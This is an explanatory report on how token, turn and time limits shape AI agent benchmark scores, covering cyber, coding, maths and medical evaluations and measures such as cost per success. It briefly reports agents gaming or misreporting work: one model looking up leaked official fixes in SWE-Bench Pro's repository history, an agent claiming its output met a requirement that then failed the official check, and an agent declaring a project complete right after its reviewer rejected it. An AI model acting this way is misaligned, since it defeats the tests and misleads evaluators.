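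Seah and colleagues tested two open models, which they called Model E and Model F, on Cybench with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Model E succeeded in about 10% of its attempts and reached the limit in about 81% of its failures. Based on those figures alone, its score with a higher limit could have been anywhere from about 10% to 83%. When the researchers doubled the limit to 5 million tokens, the score barely changed.

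This may be because Model E got stuck in loops. The logs show that it restated nearly the same reasoning from one turn to the next in 55% of its runs, compared with under 4% for Model F. Model F tended to give up instead, and reached the limit in only 19% of its Cybench failures. In one run the agent repeatedly tried to call the tool for giving up, but the system did not respond, so it kept announcing that it was giving up. Seah and colleagues conclude that the token limit did not cause Model E's failures. Their evidence is convincing for a doubling of the budget, but it doesn't rule out gains at 20 times the budget or with a scaffold that breaks the loops.

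*Agent in a Bottle* also checked how its limit had affected the results. Of its 60 runs, 21 had reached the limit of 5 million tokens, and it repeated those without the limit. Originally, 48 of the 60 results were clearly below what the underlying model achieved when it did the tasks directly. With the new runs substituted, the number was 47. Some agents improved substantially, but nearly all the results that had fallen short still did. In both of these studies, the outcome was close to the bottom of the possible range. A high share of runs stopped by the limit is a reason to test a larger budget, but it is weak evidence that the larger budget will help.

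Sometimes few runs reach the reported limit because another limit ended them first. Take the invented agent from the previous section, which uses 2.55 million tokens in 50 turns. Suppose the evaluator raises the token limit from 5 million to 50 million, but the scaffold also stops every run after 50 turns and the report does not mention this turn limit. The score stays the same, no run reaches the token limit, and the curve is flat from 2.55 million tokens onward. A reader would think the model had reached its ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn caps and timeouts can create such apparent plateaus.

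Evaluations often combine several limits. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, gave agents that answer medical questions 40 messages, 400,000 tokens and 900 seconds per run. Counting only the runs that reached the token limit would miss any that ran out of messages. Gumus also doubled the message limit for one part of the test and found that the agents' ranking on that part depended on the limit.

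A limit on a single call can have the same effect without ending the run. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), Doubao 2.1-pro had to build a financial model in a spreadsheet. It tried to write a long file in one call, reached the cap of 16,384 output tokens, and sent a command with its contents missing. It did the same on the next turn. After 19 calls and more than an hour, it had produced no workbook. The paper counts this as a run that used its full budget, but more time might only have produced more truncated files.

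Refusals, such as those Dubois and colleagues found, cause the opposite problem. If all 68 of Model B's unfinished attempts were refusals, the range of 30% to 32% would be correct for a larger budget but useless as an estimate of the model's skill, because rewording the prompt might raise the score far above 32%. A refusal can also look like a run stopped by the limit, because a model can refuse each time the scaffold prompts it to continue until it reaches the limit.

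Agents also stop early for other reasons. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents could check their remaining tokens, computing resources and time. Both projects spent less than half of their money for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The study also cites a leaderboard on which someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. A score obtained this way measures something different from a score for runs that ended when the model first stopped, even if the time limit is the same.

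A poor scaffold can push the counts in either direction. When Seah and colleagues removed the Python tool from their agents, the models found ways around it, but token use on one benchmark rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A limit that was ample with the tool could be too tight without it. A scaffold can also cause failures that no budget would fix. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, resumed the best run on each task with 12 more hours and another $10. The results did not improve, and the agents spent much of the extra time on retries. Since the scaffold stayed the same, this test makes a budget shortage a less likely cause of the failures, but it can't distinguish a weak model from a weak scaffold. Similarly, 80% is Model A's ceiling only with that scaffold. With better tools, it might succeed in some of the 20 runs in which it gave up.

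Runs are hardest to classify when the agent adjusts its work to the budget. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents about three hours for each of 90 simulated robot puzzles. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon used up the time in 82% to 94% of their failed runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and two open-weight models did so in only 1% to 14% of theirs and gave up in 54% to 86%, most often with the explanation that time was running out. A simple count of timeouts would imply that more time could not have changed the runs they gave up on, even when the agent gave the time limit as its reason for stopping.

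Pacing also makes one long run less reliable for estimating scores at smaller budgets. An agent that expects to have three hours may spend the first one exploring, so its score at the one-hour mark could understate what it would achieve with a one-hour limit. How closely models follow a budget varies. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to limit its thinking to 256 tokens, it used 433 on average, and with a target of 1,024 it used 735. Evaluators can check for pacing by running some tasks under a smaller limit and comparing the results with the score curve from the longer runs. They can also read the final messages of runs in which the agent gave up, and separately count the ones in which it cited the limit.

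## How scores change when limits are raised

Raising a limit and testing again is the direct way to find out whether it held a score down. Several groups did this in 2026. In one case the measured time horizon became about seven times as long, and in another almost nothing changed. Knowing the old limit, the new limit and what the evaluators counted as a success makes these results easier to reconcile.

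### Cyber tasks at 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular each reported testing models on a subset of their private cybersecurity tasks with limits far above the usual ones. AISI allowed 50 million total tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction. Some of the models were released in November 2025 and others earlier.

Success rates rose with the budget for both groups of models, and rose more for the newer ones. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, no model succeeded until the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, who later reused AISI's cyber data, count 71 tasks in the suite, so 8% would be about six.

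AISI's success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added 4 points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, would add about 17 points. Gaining another 17 points would require raising the budget to 1 billion tokens.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very low limit, almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. Cost per success falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. Both organizations found this pattern on their difficult tasks. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible budget for someone who wants results cheaply, but a model may still solve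 new tasks at higher limits.

AISI acknowledges that this evidence covers only cyber tasks and includes too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also can't say how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the models. The difference between old and new models is more reliable because both ran with the same type of scaffold.

### Five benchmarks outside cybersecurity

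McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the effect extends beyond cybersecurity. They used three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all with the same scaffold. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on its submissions and five times without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

They then compared the score at their own limit with the score at the highest budget they considered typical of published evaluations. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in budget. This figure is only a rough guide because it assumes that each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the score.

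| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
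| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond typical budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench is probably small mainly because they raised the budget by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is close to that on FrontierMath, though extrapolating that far from a 37% increase is risky. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached 10 million tokens.

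The starting point also explains an apparent conflict with AISI's July 2026 analysis, which draws on the same research. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. For SWE-Bench Pro, the small gain in the table starts at 16 million tokens, above the top of AISI's range. For TerminalBench, the two ranges overlap only between 7.3 million and 10 million. The results can both be true. Scores rose a lot between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and evaluators who already allow the highest typical budgets get most of that gain without raising them.

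AISI does not specify whether the 25% increase is in percentage points or relative. For a model that ends at 66%, the score at 1 million tokens would be 41% if it means percentage points and about 53% if it is relative. AISI also notes that TerminalBench scores are still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. The tenfold figure matches the low end of the typical range, 0.93 million tokens, but not the high end.

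The reported FrontierMath gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points is uncertain. The test had only 12 tasks, so solving one more task in every run would raise the score by 8.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues also say that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the starting budget of 64,000 may count only output tokens. If so, the starting point in total tokens would be higher and the gain above it somewhat smaller.

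Scores rose faster with budget for newer models on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, how fast they rose had little to do with release date. The newer models' advantage came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less from needing fewer tokens. AISI found that newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

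### Which submissions count

These gains depend on a generous scoring rule, which credited a run if any submission was correct. After each submission, the scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try something quite different. A model without feedback could therefore replace a correct answer with a wrong one and still get full credit. The rule made no difference when the model received feedback, because the run ended at the first correct answer.

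Allowing resubmission raised scores on every benchmark. Between the first submission and the best one, the average score rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, about 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Most published evaluations that state how many submissions they allow permit only one, so raising their token limits alone might produce smaller gains than McFadyen and colleagues found.

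Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Telling a model that its answer is wrong can prompt it to keep looking. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic where a program can check the answer, as with code or formal proofs, but less realistic for open-ended expert questions. For example, a doctor with a rare case has no one to confirm which of 13 diagnoses is correct.

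As a check, they rescored the no-feedback runs using only the first or only the last submission. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They report that solve rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro because models there kept correct answers once they found them. This can only be true when scoring the last submission. Resubmission without feedback added 12.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, so scoring only the first submission must lower the result by about that much.

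Repeated submissions also give an unreliable grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a language model decided whether each answer matched the reference. If this grader accepted 1% of wrong answers, a model that submitted 13 wrong answers would have about a 12% chance of passing. In their comparison of long and short runs, McFadyen and colleagues checked for unreliable grading and found that it did not explain the gains.

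On HealthBench, resubmission added 14 points, while a budget 625 times as large added 0.3. The figures differ partly because they use different scales. To measure resubmission, the researchers converted HealthBench's partial credit to pass or fail with a pass mark of 0.38, so a slightly better answer could turn a failure into a pass. A model can probably also fit several short answers into the first 16,000 tokens, in which case the typical budget already includes most of the benefit of resubmission.

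### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens per task can allow one run of 10 million tokens or ten separate runs of 1 million each. Researchers call the first option serial use of the budget and the second parallel use. A long run lets the agent build on earlier work and correct its mistakes, while separate runs let it start again from scratch, which helps if it tends to settle on a bad idea early.

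McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by reanalyzing the runs they already had. For the parallel option they used pass@10.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long run | Ten runs with a tenth of the budget each | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
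| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Ten short runs did much better than one long run on the two benchmarks without tools. On the other three, the short runs did better only when the total budget was large. Ten runs of 100,000 tokens don't help much if the agent needs 300,000 tokens to learn how the code is organized.

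Even the large gain on HealthBench is smaller than it would be if models were equally likely to succeed on every task. If a model had a 50% chance on each task, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. The actual figure is 78.4%, which means that models repeatedly fail some tasks even when they start afresh.

The newest models benefited least from separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all solved more with one run of 10 million tokens than with ten runs of 1 million each. Comparing old and new models using many short runs would therefore tend to understate the new models' capabilities.

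Pass@10 also assumes that someone can recognize the successful attempt. An attacker can do this by testing whether each exploit works. A patient who receives ten pieces of medical advice, one of them good, is hardly better off than with a single answer, because the patient can't easily tell which one is good.

### Time horizons

AISI's July analysis reports the effect of token budgets on cyber tasks as time horizons at an 80% success rate. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

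The token budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would mean doubling about every 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, since the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period, but the difference would matter to someone planning defenses against AI-assisted attacks.

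The main reason is that longer tasks take more tokens. AISI compared the human time for 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks with the smallest number of tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*a*, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0.

By this formula, a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs between 18 and 60 times as many tokens. AISI's own illustration is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures rise faster than the formula predicts, so they are best treated as rough.

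If tokens were the only obstacle, the formula would predict that a token budget 20 times larger lengthens the horizon by a factor of between 20 and about 70. The actual factor was about 7, so agents evidently also fail long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix. The measures also differ, because the formula describes the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed, while the horizon requires a model to succeed 80% of the time.

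The largest token budget AISI mentions comes from MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not.

### When four times the tokens changed little

By contrast, METR found in February 2026 that neither Claude Code nor Codex, the coding scaffolds sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, made a statistically significant difference to its measured time horizons. It tested Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, and compared the results with those from its own general-purpose scaffolds.

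Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per run. When METR plotted its horizon with Claude Code at smaller budgets, the curve had not clearly flattened by 8 million, which suggested the limit was too low. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary horizon "barely changed", and METR concluded the budget probably wasn't a major factor.

The curve may have looked unfinished because METR had added messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left. METR itself suggests that an agent that sees its budget running out may submit its answers shortly before the end. With 32 million tokens, the same agent might have taken longer to reach the same successes. If the messages had no such effect, the shape of the curve would have implied gains from a higher limit, but those gains didn't appear.

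METR's result doesn't refute AISI's, because METR multiplied the budget by 4 and AISI by 20, and they tested different models on different kinds of work. METR also gives no figures for the 32-million-token run and says only that little changed. Still, METR directly tested a larger budget on the kind of software tasks that many people care about most, and AISI cites METR's results as a sign that its own cyber findings may not hold for all software engineering.

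### More reasoning in each call

The score curves from AISI and from McFadyen and colleagues can never go down, because a run that contains a correct submission keeps its credit whatever the model does next. Evidence that extra work can lower scores has to come from separate runs, and most of it comes from experiments with reasoning effort.

A higher effort setting differs from a higher limit because it changes how the model works from the first call onward. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Higher effort often raised the total score, but models also failed tasks they had solved at a lower setting. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort on TerminalBench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell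 from 76 to 73 of 89.

That drop is weak evidence that higher effort hurt performance. Each model attempted each TerminalBench task only once per setting, and 13 coin tosses would split eight to five or more unevenly over half the time. Sun and colleagues also examined four independent runs per task on another coding benchmark and found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. They use the term "observed reversals" and don't claim that higher effort made success on those tasks less likely.

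The extra cost is much better established. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for these tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and its runs grew from about 15 model calls to 28. Turning reasoning off could also make runs longer. On tasks it solved either way, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 with low effort. With a 15-turn limit, an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model can't solve some of these tasks.

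Some of the gain from higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from leaked answers. The original environment can contain the project's later history, including the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked at the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Larger token budgets may carry the same risk because they give an agent more chances to find a leaked answer.

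Sun and colleagues suggest starting each task at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an outside check finds the answer wrong. On TerminalBench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 88.6% of tasks this way, compared with 83.0% at the highest effort alone, and cost 17% less. The comparison somewhat favors the retry method, because that method gets two attempts at the hard tasks.

Other experiments give mixed results, often within the same benchmark. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, higher effort raised one model's score (Sol, from 59.5% to 74.0%) and lowered another's (Gemini, from 15.5% to 8.0%) on the same 200 questions.

 

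The averages don't show that scores on some topics rose while others fell. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress in transparent materials, though each of these figures is based on only ten questions.

In *Reveree* (2026), where agents work out what compiled programs do, Opus scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra-high. These scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so each drop may be a single task. OpenAI's Codex improved from 0.241 to 0.345 at its highest setting, after doing worse at medium. *Reveree* also found that most long runs were failed attempts that continued without making progress.

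The clearest gains come from single questions with definite answers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report on that model, shows that more effort did not lower the score on any of eight reasoning benchmarks. On one set of very hard maths problems, the score rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. When the same model worked as a coding agent, higher effort always produced more output, but the success rate was only loosely related to effort. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) likewise found that more effort did not always help Kimi K3 on four benchmarks. Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

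### Research tasks that last hours

Longer limits could raise scores on machine-learning research tasks, because an agent can keep running experiments and improving its result. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025) compared agents with human experts on such tasks. With 2 hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 8 hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents of that time gained less from additional hours than the experts did.

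METR has since proposed a measure based on this crossing point, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. METR illustrates it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor.

More recent agents do make use of longer limits. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested a machine-learning agent under different time limits and found that its results improved steadily as the limit rose. But its results after the same number of hours differed considerably depending on the limit it had been given. The prompts were almost identical apart from the time limit and the reminders of how much time was left, so the agent seems to have planned around its deadline.

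EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (November 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on Induction Labs' FrontierML benchmark with larger "compute and data budgets". Those budgets may be resources for the agents' experiments, in which case the result is only weak evidence about limits on the agents themselves. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) and Bespoke Labs both found that the budget can also change which agent ranks first on long research tasks.

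### Which tasks respond to a larger budget

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra budget helps when the model can use it for something productive, such as searching, running code, or testing and revising an answer. AISI also sees the strongest gains where agents can check their work. In a hacking task, the agent can check immediately whether a password works, and a failed attempt often reveals something about the system. On HealthBench, where models write medical advice without tools and have nothing to test it against, all six models' scores leveled off within 16,000 tokens.

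SWE-Bench Pro fits this explanation less well. Agents can run the code they write, yet going from 16 million to 30 million tokens barely raised scores. Their own checks may miss errors that the scoring tests catch. In one of Sun and colleagues' TerminalBench examples, the agent reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output then failed the official check. But even when models received feedback from McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold that an answer was wrong, almost all the failed SWE-Bench Pro runs ended with the model repeating itself, seemingly out of new approaches long before it ran out of tokens.

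Humanity's Last Exam is an exception because models gained a lot there without any tools. Much of the gain depended on the evaluator telling them which answers were wrong, and scores kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions. This feedback apparently helped them in some of the ways that running a program does in other tasks.

The effect of a larger budget also depends on the length of the task. It can't help with a question that the model answers or gives up on after 5,000 tokens, but it can decide the result of a simulated attack that takes an expert 20 hours. This probably helps explain why the cyber results are so strong, since AISI's tasks combine long chains of work with immediate feedback.

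A flaw in the test can also keep a score flat. McFadyen and colleagues list several possible reasons for the HealthBench result: the models may lack the medical knowledge, the scaffold may suit the task badly, or the grader may be unable to recognize a better answer. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a coding agent got the same scores at all five effort levels on two tasks. The researchers had chosen one of the tasks because the agent got 29 of 31 operations correct and so seemed to have room to improve. Errors in the researchers' checking program had caused the two failures, and once they fixed the program, the agent scored 31 out of 31 at every level.

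## How to tell whether a limit was high enough

Rerunning an evaluation at a higher limit is expensive, but the score curve from the original runs, unlike the final score alone, often shows whether it would be worth doing. If the curve flattened long before the limit, a somewhat higher limit would probably have changed little. If the curve was still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do with the same setup.

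### The slope at the limit

McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score was rising when the budget ran out. They compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling of tokens by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it into points per tenfold increase. They call growth weak if this slope is below 1 point.

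Suppose a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at its limit of 10 million. The slope is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so 43% is a lower bound. The model might not score 53% at 100 million tokens, because the curve could flatten just past the limit. If only 4% of runs failed by reaching the limit, more tokens alone could not raise the score above 47%.

McFadyen and colleagues applied the test to all seven of their benchmarks:

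| Benchmark | Token limit | Models still rising at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | 50 million | All 10 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | All 6 |
| The Last Ones | 100 million | 3 of 5 |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | Most of the newer models, but not the two oldest |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | Mixed |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 2 of 6 with feedback, 1 of 6 without |
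| HealthBench | 10 million | None of 6 |

Only the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, leveled off on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack's steps on average, which left less room to improve.

The 1-point threshold is very low for small benchmarks, since it corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 runs with feedback and 60 without. One extra success in 60 runs adds 1.7 points. If it comes during the last doubling, the slope is 5.5, which is enough for the model to count as still rising. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 runs, two such successes are enough. This may be why the SWE-Bench Pro results look haphazard. Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 was above it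 only with feedback. Even where the slope was above 1, a larger budget would have added little, since only 0.3% of all the SWE-Bench Pro runs with feedback used up their budget.

The test also covers only one doubling. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the chance of solving any particular task tends to rise within a fairly narrow range of budgets, roughly in an S shape. The curve for a whole benchmark looks smooth because different tasks become solvable at different budgets. If no tasks in a benchmark become solvable between 5 million and 10 million tokens, the slope at 10 million will be zero, even if the model would solve several more at 20 million. An evaluator who sees a flat curve at the limit should therefore check whether any unsolved tasks plausibly need a slightly larger budget.

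### How many runs it takes to show a plateau

The two scores in the slope test come from the same runs, which removes a lot of noise. Their difference is the share of runs that first succeeded in the second half of the budget. With 3 such runs out of 100, a 95% confidence interval for that share is about 0.6% to 8.5%, which puts the slope between about 2 and 28 points per tenfold increase in the budget. This estimate is imprecise, but it shows that the curve was rising. If the evaluator had made 100 new runs at each limit, the difference between 40% and 43% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is too large to show whether the curve was rising.

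Showing that a curve is flat is much harder. If none of 100 runs succeeds in the second half of the budget, the true share of runs that succeed there could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean a slope of 10. Ruling out a slope of 1 would take about 1,000 runs with no late successes. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real requirement is higher.

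Published curves usually have fewer runs than this. AISI warned that the plateaus in its March 2026 cyber results could shift with larger samples. A small evaluation can therefore show fairly convincingly that a limit was too low, but rarely that it was high enough.

Evaluators can get more from the same money by choosing the number of runs as the results come in. AISI describes a method that continues sampling where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimate reaches a precision set in advance. For checking whether a limit was high enough, the most useful extra runs would be on tasks that the model has solved only once or only near the limit. More runs on tasks it always solves in the first few minutes would add almost nothing.

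Statistical models can also help. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of AI models from 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens each, at most 20 million tokens in total. The full evaluation had five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and could use up to 27 billion. But they also found that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict from limited data, so short runs can't replace long ones for finding out what a model can do at its best.

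### Cost per success

A score curve shows how the score changes with budget, but not whether the improvement is worth the money. Cost per success helps with that judgment. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for this measure because, at $1 per run, an attacker with a 1% success rate can expect to succeed after spending about $100, even though the rate sounds harmless.

With invented numbers for one model at three limits, the calculation looks like this:

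| Average cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5% | $20 | $20 |
| $4 | 25% | $16 | $15 |
| $10 | 30% | about $33 | $120 |

Cost per success falls at first because the $1 limit stops most runs too early. It then rises because raising the limit from $4 to $10 adds $6 to the cost of the average run but only 5 percentage points to the success rate.

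AISI suggests using the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending, but this is a poor way to find the most a model can do. In the table, cost per success is lowest at $4 per run, but the success rate is 5 points higher at $10. The additional successes may include the hardest tasks in the set, which could matter most for a risk assessment.

The gap can be very large if each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate, as it roughly did in AISI's cyber tests. Suppose a model begins to succeed at a budget *b*₀, and a run's cost is proportional to its budget *b*. Cost per success is then proportional to *b* ÷ ln(*b*/*b*₀), which is lowest when *b* is about 2.7 times *b*₀. If each doubling adds 4 points, the model succeeds in only about 6% of runs at that budget, compared with 24% at 64 times *b*₀. In practice, successful runs stop early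 and cost less than the limit allows, so cost per success is lowest at a somewhat higher budget.

Irregular gives two examples from its own tests. On a challenge involving misuse of cryptography, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a harder one, which involved moving between machines on a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Successful runs on the harder challenge cost only $7.15 on average, so nearly all the money went to failures, some of which ran for up to 1,000 turns. A lower turn limit might have made each success much cheaper.

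These figures are also very uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

Cost per success is undefined when a model never succeeds. Irregular recommends that evaluators report how much they spent before stopping, since a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The amount spent also gives a rough lower bound on cost per success. With no successes in *n* independent runs, the success rate is probably below 3/*n*, so cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent. That is about $3,300 after spending $10,000, and 67 cents after spending $2. The bound applies only to the limit tested, because fewer, longer runs might succeed for less.

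Irregular acknowledges that prices change and suggests reporting token counts as well as dollars. Cost per success also matters less if an attacker can't keep trying, for example because a failed attempt would alert the target.

### Fixed spending, plateaus and fixed scores

Evaluators who don't want to publish a whole curve have to choose a number to represent it. METR (2026) reviews the options in a July note and calls the budget "expenditure", which can mean money, tokens or time. The three most relevant to limits are:

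- **Score at fixed expenditure.** This is the usual benchmark score. In the invented table, it is 25% at $4 per run.
- **Score at a practical plateau.** The evaluator raises the budget until further spending adds little, and reports the score there. The invented model has no such score yet. Between $4 and $10 it was still gaining about 13 points per tenfold increase.
- **Expenditure at fixed score.** The evaluator picks a target and reports what it costs to reach. A 25% success rate costs $4 per run. The table gives no figure for 40%, because the model never got there.

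METR considers a score at fixed expenditure sufficient if scores level off early, and less useful if they keep rising at high budgets. Evaluators sometimes choose a low budget deliberately. In a post that METR quotes, AISI explains that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons. Such a cap can help distinguish between models, but the result would badly mislead a reader who took it as the most the models could do.

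A score at a practical plateau is closer to what most readers assume a score means. Kwa, West and colleagues, who introduced METR's time horizons in a 2025 paper, report that their token limits were high enough for models' success rates to plateau. But a plateau score is undefined if the success rate never levels off, and evaluators have to decide what counts as level. By the 1-point rule, the invented model had not reached a plateau at $10, but it had if the evaluator ignores gains below 15 points per tenfold increase.

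The cost of reaching a fixed score works well for tracking how quickly that level of performance becomes cheaper. It is of little use for tasks that only the newest models can solve, because the cost for older models is unknown or infinite.

If a curve is still rising at the highest budget an evaluator can afford, METR suggests reporting the returns to further spending. For a curve that rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget, this could be the number of points gained each time the budget doubles. Other curves follow a power law, where multiplying the budget by one fixed factor always multiplies the score by another fixed factor. For example, the score might double every time spending quadruples. METR adds that there may be no consistent relationship, in which case the evaluator would need to report the curve itself.

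### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for its evaluations by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more compute. It has not yet published a rule or a list of budgets.

Reach and average score can lead to different conclusions about whether a limit was high enough. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks five times each, and its score rises from 40% to 43% between 5 million and 10 million tokens. It might have solved three new tasks in every run, or it might have solved the same tasks more reliably. The slope is about 10 in both cases, but reach rises only in the first. In the second, 5 million tokens was enough to find out which tasks the model can solve, but not how often it solves them.

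McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if at least two runs solve it, to exclude lucky successes. With five runs, a task that the model solves 50% of the time passes this test 81% of the time, while one that it solves 10% of the time passes only 8% of the time. The rule is reasonable for deciding what a model can do reproducibly, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success in ten. Even when a larger budget no longer brings more tasks within reach, the evaluation could still miss abilities that matter under Irregular's cost measure.

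An evaluator can roughly estimate the necessary budget from the length of the tasks before any testing. AISI's power law, in which the tokens needed rise with human time to the power of about 0.7 to 1.0, implies that a task eight times as long needs about four to eight times as many tokens. If an agent needs 2 million tokens for a one-hour task, the evaluator should expect it to need roughly 9 to 16 million for an eight-hour task. A limit of 5 million tokens would then be ample for the one-hour task but probably too low for the eight-hour task.

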